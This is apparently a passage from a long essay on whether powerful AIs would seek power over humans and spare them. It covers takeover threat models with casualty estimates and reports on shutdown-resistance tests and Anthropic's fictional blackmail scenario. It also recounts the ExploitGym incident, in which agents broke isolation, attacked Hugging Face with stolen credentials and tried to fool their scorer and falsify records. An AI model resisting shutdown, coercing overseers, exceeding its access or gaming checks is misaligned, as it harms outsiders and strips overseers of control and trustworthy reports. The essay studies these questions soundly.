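In the theorists' sense of the word, one agent can have power without another having less. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they're so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree, so each has absolute power over the pizza. An AI might have similar power over people who went along with whatever it suggested, and they might have the same power over the AI. Tarsney thinks that once agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's.

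Even then, getting rid of humans might not keep more options open. Gallow points out that you tend to face more decisions when you deal with other agents, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices. A plan to eliminate humans could also leave much to chance, because its outcome would depend on how they responded.

We can add people to the two-door example. Suppose the AI has avoided shutdown and is in the room behind the right door. People will let it have B or C, but they will stop it from having D unless it overpowers them. With random values, D is the best of the three only one time in three. The rest of the time, the AI gains nothing by overpowering anyone, although it had a reason to avoid shutdown. If the values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and overpowering people costs the AI 0.1, the chance that D is worth it is

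(1 − 0.1)³ / 3 ≈ 0.24.

Suppose an AI could bring about 99 outcomes, each equally likely to be the one it most wants, and people would block 97 of them. Its preferred outcome would then be a blocked one about 98% of the time. So how strong a reason an AI has to control people depends on how many of the outcomes it might want they would block, and on how hard they would be to overpower. Few people would object to a machine whose goal was to fetch a cup of coffee or prove a theorem, but nearly everyone would object to one whose goal was to turn the Earth into paperclips. That machine would have a reason to control people because they would try to stop it, apart from any value in keeping its options open.

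## What it would cost a powerful AI to leave humans alone

People might try to stop an AI from turning the Earth into paperclips, but an AI with a decisive advantage could ignore them and would not need to bargain with them. Their survival would depend on how much of its goal it had to give up to spare them, and on whether it cared about them at all. Most people on both sides of this dispute think it would have to give up only a tiny fraction of what it had, but they disagree about whether it would do even that.

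### A gap for the sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm. The Earth would go dark unless the AI left a gap. To work out what the gap would cost, we need the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of radius R, about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere of radius d, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The share is therefore

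πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replies by comparing the Sun's output to the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to that fortune, is about $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but that gives him no reason to send it to you. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on. He wouldn't pay you $77 for an Oreo either, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

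When the same argument appeared on LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, readers pointed out that Arnault does give to charity. One thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Another replied that humans would not be the only candidates for charity, because if a future GPT-100 gave us an Earth, all the GPT-99s might want one too.

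Yudkowsky claimed only that a powerful mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal that doesn't interest it, not that billionaires never give money away. He is right about an AI that only wants paperclips. He added that if an AI did care about us, the solar system wouldn't have to be large for it to leave us what we need. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The size of the solar system therefore matters mainly if the AI cares about people a little, enough to give up a ten-billionth of its energy but not a tenth.

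The gap alone wouldn't keep the Earth habitable. The collectors would have to shed their waste heat as infrared, and one LessWrong reader noted that the Earth would by default receive about as much energy from this infrared as from sunlight. With the gap open, it would receive both, or about twice the energy it gets now. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a rough calculation puts the Earth's average temperature at about 1.19 times its current level, up from 288 kelvin to about 343, or from 15 °C to 70 °C. The AI would have to aim the infrared elsewhere, or build and maintain a shield, for as long as it wanted people to live.

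An AI might also stop at a few gigawatts and never build the swarm. Yudkowsky replied that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He expects training on hard problems to produce tenacious systems, like the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn. A LessWrong reader offered a counterexample, HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its developers trained it to maximise its chance of winning, and it often takes longer than necessary to finish once a win is certain. One would expect this from an agent with a bounded goal, since a slow win counts for as much as a quick one. But the example doesn't address Yudkowsky's point about the company, which would still want to build something more ambitious.

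### Burning the biosphere

The AI could also burn living things for energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that an average square metre of land holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its biomass and receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. Burning everything on it would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunshine. The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, which makes 1.5 × 10²² joules in all. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, and

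1.5 × 10²² / 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵.

An AI that could collect all the Sun's energy would get as much as this from it in 40 millionths of a second.

The AI could still take both, but the biomass would be most useful early on. The same 1.5 × 10²² joules would cover humanity's present energy use for about 26 years, which could greatly help an AI that had just taken over and was still confined to Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that this head start could let an AI reach galaxies it would otherwise miss.

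### The cost of a delay

The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are steadily passing out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away. If it left a year later, its range would be about one light year shorter. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of reachable space lost in that year is about

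3 / (16 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in five billion. A month's delay would lose about one part in 64 billion.

These fractions are minute, but the materials and sunlight that people need are a far smaller fraction of what the AI could have. If it could reach ten billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, it would have 10²¹ stars. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would lose it 4.5 parts in ten billion of the output of one of them. A month's delay would hold up every probe the AI sent, and would lose it more than ten billion billion times as much.

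In his comments on Soares's post, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". He estimated that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He thought that people who shared MIRI's expectation of sudden AI progress should expect a delay of only hours or days.

Ryan Greenblatt makes similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). In the comments, he describes how an AI might keep the delay short. It could build factories at full speed until it could make shelters, pause to move everyone into them, and then resume building. He thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month. Sparing the planet as well, by doing more of the building in space, would probably delay it by less than a year and certainly, in his view, by less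 than three. Giving people a whole star later on would take almost none of the AI's resources.

Conversely, we can ask how long a delay the AI would accept if it were willing to give up a certain share of everything it could have.

| Share the AI would give up | Delay it would accept |
|---|---|
| One part in a billion | about 5 years |
| One part in ten billion | about 6 months |
| One part in a hundred billion | about 19 days |
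| One part in a trillion | about 2 days |

At the top of Christiano's range, the AI would delay long enough to preserve the whole planet. At the bottom, it would have two days to get eight billion people into shelters, which is probably too little time unless its factories are extremely fast. "Slight concern" could therefore mean anything from a habitable Earth to almost certain death for most people.

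Christiano thinks the concern could easily be strong enough. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many things, such as preserving the environment or showing respect to gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist.

All of these figures assume a patient AI. If an AI valued output a year from now 5% less than output today, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4% of the total value, over a hundred million times as much as a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less to gain from a slow takeover and would be more willing to accept deals. A narrow goal can make an AI either very impatient or indifferent to delay. An AI that needs paperclips within a week can't wait a month, but one that wants a single proof, with no deadline, loses nothing by waiting and has no use for distant galaxies.

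A short delay could also matter more if several AIs were competing for the same territory, because one that stopped to build shelters might lose a large part of its share to the others. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

### Slight concern and whole galaxies

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about humans doesn't imply giving them a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches instead of putting 1% toward apples. If sparing the Earth means giving up a galaxy, the AI loses a hundred billion stars, however many other galaxies it has.

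Suppose an AI values each extra galaxy as much as the last, and also places some fixed value on human survival. With ten billion galaxies in reach, it loses about 0.16 of a galaxy, or 16 billion stars, if sparing humans delays it by a month. It will accept the delay only if it values human survival more than everything it could do with those stars, so an AI willing to give up only a thousand stars for us would still kill us. Theorem 3 of Benson-Tilsen and Soares describes the same situation, in which an agent cares about the human region but could gain more from using it.

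Greenblatt replied that he had in mind a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources even after learning how vast they were. He thinks people are often like this, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he conceded that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to ignore the size of what it was giving up, since the same habit would make it worse at many other things.

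The objection is correct about an AI that weighs everything in a single total, as the paperclip maximiser does. A faint liking for humans would not change what such an AI did. But concern for people could instead be a rule against killing them, which the AI would follow whether doing so lost it one star or a billion. Nobody has shown which form training will produce, and the form could matter more than the strength of the concern.

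### How many people would die

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive at the time would die on average, and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so his reasoning is more useful than the exact figures. He separates three causes of death.

The biggest is industrial expansion. He thinks an AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, for example by boiling the oceans with waste heat. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%, which gives

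0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

as the chance that people are safe from this cause. He then raises it to about 75%, because some AIs would have a much stronger motive and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. A small motive might fail because the AI was impatient, because it was racing other AIs, or because it had so many tiny priorities that it never got round to this one.

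The second cause is the takeover itself. If expansion doesn't wipe people out, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. A weaker AI is more likely to need mass killing to win or keep power. The third cause is an AI that wants people dead or drastically altered, perhaps because training gave it an odd preference. He puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8%, and of extinction at 4%.

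Commenters disagreed most about the takeover. One thought that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots, because this would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt answered that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. He added that mass killing would provoke a stronger response from the survivors, and that the AI could build up its power gradually instead. Others replied that coup leaders want a population to rule over, while an AI might not.

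In a reply on LessWrong, John-Clark Levin argues that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. He doubts that billions of people would passively let factories kill them. He thinks they would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or force it to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage up to a point, but once they fail, deaths rise very steeply. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, although about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

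Levin estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If one does, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

Levin and Greenblatt disagree partly about when the killing would happen. An AI has a strong reason to kill people who resist while they can still hurt it. Once it has a decisive advantage, resistance barely affects it, and it could put people in shelters against their will. Levin thinks that for this to happen, the AI would have to disarm humanity almost instantly and have a preference for keeping people alive that was neither too weak nor too strong. The airliner comparison adds little, because the forces in a plane crash are not evidence about what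 an AI would want. Greenblatt's average is also compatible with an outcome near either extreme, since half of all people would die on average if extinction and complete survival were equally likely.

Levin also objects that a rogue AI might not calculate how many galaxies it would give up by sparing humans. He says that when present systems defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a deluded or deliberately malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if this endangered its other aims. Because it would be hostile, humans would not be safe even if it had to give up very little to spare them.

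### Whether any concern would last

An AI that is completely indifferent to people would not give up even one star for them unless somebody else gave it something in return. Greenblatt thinks aliens that the AI met later might reward it for having kept humans alive. He also considers acausal trade, in which two parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Such an offer could persuade a paperclip maximiser if the reward was paperclips. One commenter objected that distant trading partners might want different things, and that some would offer just as much for humans in frozen storage. Soares has said that the version of acausal trade known as evidential cooperation looks like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examines it.

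Otherwise, human survival depends on whether training leaves the AI with some concern for existing people, and whether that concern lasts as the AI becomes more capable. Christiano expects some concern because preferences seem to form messily. Greenblatt expects that ordinary commercial training could produce a small preference for respecting what existing people want, even without a serious effort to align the AI. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of kindness.

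But as Soares warned, an AI might care only about something that resembles humans. *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human kindness depends on many particular details. Those details would be different in a very different mind, so the result would probably not look like kindness to us. The essay adds that power corrupts humans and might corrupt an AI in a different way that nobody had thought to guard against.

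A more capable AI could also become able to get what it wants without looking after people. Suppose an AI likes humans to praise its work. While it is weak, it can get praise only from living people, so it has a reason to look after them. Once it is powerful enough, it could run crude simulations of people who praise it all day, and the same preference would no longer give it a reason to protect living people.

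One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that concern precise enough to survive this would be a sign that alignment had largely worked, in which case the AI wouldn't have taken over. This is a good reason to expect less kindness from AIs that do take over, but it isn't conclusive, because an AI could want people to live and still want to run everything itself.

Humans may not be a very encouraging example either. Another commenter imagined a planet whose inhabitants sincerely want to build a paperclip maximiser and let it turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. Many people would want to intervene by force, even though they care about the inhabitants. An AI that cared about us might likewise want to use force to stop us from acting on some of our wishes.

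*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a 2024 LessWrong post, described the dispute as unresolved. Argument alone probably can't settle it. Someone would have to find out what concern for humans training produces, and then whether that concern lasts in an AI that people can't correct, which no one could safely test.

### Survival without control

Even in the optimistic estimates, people lose control of their future. In Redwood Research's account, an AI with very little concern for humans might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in shelters. Or it might scan their brains and run them as software, which could take even fewer resources. Greenblatt counts scanning as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection, and his commenters argued about whether most people would.

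An AI that moved everyone into shelters for their own protection would dominate them, because it would decide where they lived and what they could do. It would probably also want to stop them from building a rival AI. Soares argued that killing people would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what a human body needs, and would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. If that is right, fear of a rival is a poor reason for such an AI to kill people. But people under that kind of guard would have no way to switch the AI off or change its goal, however well it treated them.

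## What present systems do when people stand in the way

No present AI could dominate humanity. But language models now run programs, read email and work on a single task for days. Researchers have observed what they do when a person is about to switch them off, or when a task's rules keep them from scoring well. In each case, we can ask whether the system acted against people, tried to keep them from stopping it, or simply disregarded the people it affected.

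### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the best-known tests in 2025. A model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it received a message that requesting another problem would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper arguing that a safe superintelligence must not value its own preservation, reports that the tests included more than 100,000 trials on 13 models.

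OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, according to Thorstad. When the user's message also told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions, which looks like the opposite result. The conflicting results probably come from different versions of the test, since Palisade sometimes put the instruction in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. If so, the model's behavior depended heavily on where the instruction appeared, which would be odd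 if the model were determined to survive.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team put Gemini 2.5 Pro through a close copy of Palisade's test, 1,000 times in each version. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade did, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down. Trying to save its answers first counted as a failure.

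| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice arrives in the middle of the task | 7% |
| The user has also warned Gemini that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user has said that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but Gemini also learns that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
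| The original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. Compliance in all of 1,000 runs is fairly strong evidence of how a model behaves under one set of instructions. If Gemini's true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Such a record is much weaker evidence about other instructions, and the team accepts that resistance might return in a modified version.

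When Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning cited a need to finish the maths, or at least not lose its work. In a third of its failures in the first version and 89% in the second, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the tests point to accidents caused by unclear instructions rather than to a model pursuing aims of its own.

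A commenter answered that this explanation is still worrying. A model can work out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and comply only because it currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter added that developers can't forbid every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that "shutdown would stop me from finishing this task" is narrow reasoning, and that he saw no sign of a general habit of self-preservation. The commenter thought this narrow reasoning was the entire danger, since a smarter model would apply it to more tasks.

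Their disagreement is easier to see with symbols. Suppose a model gives weight t to finishing its task, s to obeying the shutdown instruction, and v to staying in operation for its own sake. It complies if

s > t + v.

With the original instructions, s and t may be close, because the user seems to want both things, so even a model with v = 0 might resist. Stating the priority raises s. Once the maths is finished, t is zero, so if the model complies, s must be greater than v. The experiments therefore indicate that any wish to survive in these models is weaker than a plain instruction. They can't rule out such a wish entirely, and Google DeepMind says that its results don't rule out a mild preference.

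The version with the late shutdown request also comes closest to testing LeCun's remark that the coffee robot will let you turn it off once it has delivered the coffee. The models did let people turn them off. Omohundro and Russell predicted resistance while a task is unfinished, so this result doesn't count against them.

Google DeepMind makes Gemini, so it has some interest in an innocent explanation. A one-week replication on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, also favoured a mundane cause. Its author still wanted to know whether more pressure or a different shutdown mechanism could bring the resistance back.

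Thorstad compares this behaviour to his dog's: the dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it on command. He adds that the maths tests involved no significant harm and covered only one kind of task, and that one model out of 13 accounted for most of the persistent resistance. These points are fair. The models tried to avoid a shutdown by interfering with a script, which hurt nobody.

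Removing the unfinished task altogether would be a better way to detect a wish to survive. *Existential Indifference* describes a 2026 benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that comes close to this. A model has to decide whether new software should replace old, and the researchers tell it in some runs that it is the old system and in others that it is the new one. If it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, its reasoning is biased towards itself, which unclear instructions wouldn't easily explain.

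### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), models acted against fictional people. In the case that drew the most attention, as Thorstad recounts it, Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another scenario, models let someone die by failing to act.

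The model might have objected to the shutdown itself or to its effect on the goal it had been given. To separate these motives, Anthropic varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the model faced replacement. Models threatened with replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail even when their goal did not conflict with the company's plans.

This is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Bostrom's account of goal preservation implies that an agent that cared only about its goal would have little reason to stop a successor with the same goal from taking over. So the result is some evidence that v is above zero. But the models may also have been continuing a story. The emails contained a secret, a deadline and one obvious use for the secret, and models trained on an enormous amount of fiction could predict what usually happens next. That explanation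 is only partly comforting, because blackmail would harm a real supervisor just as much if the model were playing a role.

Anthropic also added explicit warnings against harmful conduct, but some of it continued, so clear instructions were less reliable here than in the maths tests.

Whichever explanation is right, the blackmail was an attempt to escape the supervisor's control through coercion. Claude offered to stay silent if it was kept running, so nothing suggests that the aim was to make the supervisor suffer. The aim was to control one decision, which is much less than dominating people.

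### Tests on newer models

The 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers a wider range of behaviour. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes it as 76 handwritten scenarios in six categories, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and deception. In the later paper, a second model judges whether each answer proposes or endorses such behaviour. A model can therefore get a bad result for writing a plan without acting on it, in a scenario designed to elicit one.

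There is good reason to suspect that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Earlier stages of training mostly teach a model to imitate text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching an objective by whatever route works. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examines this in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model showed instrumental behaviour in 25.0% of scenarios before this training, 46.1% about 200 steps in, and 11.8% by the end.

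Those percentages represent 19, 35 and 9 answers across 76 scenarios, so a few disputed judgements could change them by several points. Alparslan and colleagues report that their judges agreed only moderately. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% before this training to 22.4% after it. This is reasonable evidence that rewarding a model for results doesn't always push it steadily towards power, at least in these models and on questions of this kind.

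Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models low-stakes command-line tasks meant to be closer to ordinary work. In each task, breaking an instruction would be useful for certain goals, and they scored what the models did. They varied how clear the instructions were, whether anyone was monitoring, and whether the model could finish the task honestly. Most of the models broke instructions in this way at least occasionally, but such violations were rare across the 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the violations, and three of the tasks for 84.9%.

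These results support neither the claim that any capable model will take whatever is useful to it nor the claim that models do so only in melodramatic stories.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models, and their result is the hardest to fit into either account. Fortune (2026) reported that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good working history. Google DeepMind had found that models almost never schemed or sabotaged anything to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, which companies' real prompts almost never do. But Dawn Song, a researcher on the new study, said that its prompts contained no such language.

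Gemini was not saving itself, and nobody had told it that its task was especially important. We wouldn't expect this behaviour if models resisted shutdown only to finish their own work. Perhaps the model had learned loyalty from human writing, as it might learn blackmail. In any case, the behaviour weakens human control over a system without any sign of hostility to humans, and it suggests that a model's assigned task is not always the only thing that guides it.

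### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

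METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

The agents harmed outsiders. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts belonging to customers of other companies.

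Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that set. Within hours, the agents had deduced their flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues.

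They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR used AI systems to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining, with as many labels as applied.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
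| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. METR gives this less weight, because many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, so the general picture is more reliable than the exact counts. The listed motives don't include ruling or harming people.

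### Knowing and going on

Early reports suggested that the agents might not have understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they may not have considered it cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Carreira may well be right about the caution, but METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued after reasoning, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Unclear instructions explain much less here than in the maths tests, because these agents had clear instructions to use only the intended weakness.

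A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another declined on ethical grounds to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. When one agent proposed using a hijacked account to email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

The attack mostly showed disregard for outsiders, but not complete indifference, since an agent with no concern for them would not have worried about an email. These agents seem to have cared somewhat about outsiders, but they usually cared more about finishing a test. They resemble the agent in Theorem 3 of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which cares a little about a region but takes its resources anyway.

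The agents also escaped control during the attack by breaking out of the isolation that OpenAI had set up, to get information and tools that might help them pass. Many also wanted to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful tests of a way to do so. METR found that the aim was to fool the automated scorer, and that agents only rarely and weakly reasoned about hiding from humans. But only three to six agents, by METR's count, considered alerting anyone, and none did. One explained that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

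People could have stopped the agents much earlier, but they didn't know what was happening. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about related activity on 27 June, and staff decided they didn't need to halt the run. A week later, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity from it until 19 July.

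### What the agents did for one another

Some of these agents' conduct would be very hard to understand if they had valued their own continued operation above everything else. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed volunteers for experiments that could crash an agent's machine or ruin its chance of passing. Agents recruited others that had little computing budget left, sometimes pressuring them heavily, and asked one to accept "permadeath". Several agreed. One with a large budget hesitated, then wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational", because it believed the scorer would fail it anyway.

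Others refused after a similar calculation. An agent that had proposed planting a trap to learn about the scorer estimated that the flag it already had was more than 90% likely to work, and that a more ambitious version of the trap had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its result. It removed the trap minutes before submitting. This fits Carlsmith's point that an agent with a good alternative has less reason to take risks.

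Yet many agents helped others when it did nothing for their own task. They shared discoveries, passed on notes when their own runs were ending, and rarely tried to benefit from the group without contributing. An agent that pursued only its own score would have helped less. OpenAI thinks the habit began in training, where some models learned to work together through an official tool and then did the same through unauthorised channels.

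Barnett doubts that AIs would naturally unite, but these agents did so within hours. Nearly all of them were copies of a single research model, though, and they united around a test rather than against humans. Models from different companies might not cooperate as readily.

The group also gathered resources for general use, including credentials, internet access and shared tools, often without a clear idea of what it would need them for. One agent wrote, in METR's paraphrase, that generic capabilities could be useful to its community of peers. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a chess robot would break into other machines and acquire resources. Many of the ExploitGym agents acted much as he described while trying to pass a test, although their assignment already involved hacking and they had learned to be persistent.

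### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI calls the episode an "outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, great persistence and agents leading one another off course through their messages. It also found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one case, a model had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. The model took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received its reward. Attempts of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

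In the experiment by Alparslan and colleagues, instrumental answers had become less common by the end of training. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OLMo answered written questions, while OpenAI's models learned from tasks that sometimes rewarded going out of bounds. The behavior that training rewards may matter more than whether training rewards results at all.

This incident was probably not an outlier. Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes, and that METR has recorded dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. Those may all have been smaller, but developers' preferences alone will not make impossible tasks and persistent agents rare.

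OpenAI's more encouraging result came from preliminary experiments, in which the models were over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the system prompt and software that customers use. This matches the sharp effect of instructions in the shutdown tests. But the safeguard depends on the model continuing to give instructions a great deal of weight, which was the commenter's worry about Gemini.

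### Tendencies and goals

Boudry could fairly point out that none of these systems showed an urge to rule. OpenAI says in its summary that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, which is a weaker claim than saying the models wanted power.

But the agents had no use for ruling anyone. Each had a single test to pass in a run that lasted days at most, and it would gain nothing from holding power after the run ended. They also had nothing like a decisive advantage. Hugging Face was able to revoke their access, and one agent mistook the failure for a busy server and decided to wait. Someone who thinks machines have no drive to dominate would expect no attempt at domination here, and so would someone who thinks they seek power only when it serves a goal. We therefore can't use the incident to decide which of them is right about an AI with longer plans.

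It is also unclear whether the models have lasting goals. A language model can keep pursuing a test result for three days and then pursue something different in its next run. Redwood's narrow sense of "motivation", a tendency that training has strengthened, may describe the ExploitGym agents better than a final goal does. Their written reasoning is good evidence about such tendencies, but METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. The same model ran about 5% of the attackers, and METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

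METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. It looked only at events up to 13 July, but agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems in the following days.

The evidence is strongest against the idea that a system with a narrow task will use only narrow means. To get a passing grade, the agents broke into the systems of a company that had no part in the test. Capable engineers had set the task, the rules forbade what the agents did, and many of the agents knew that.
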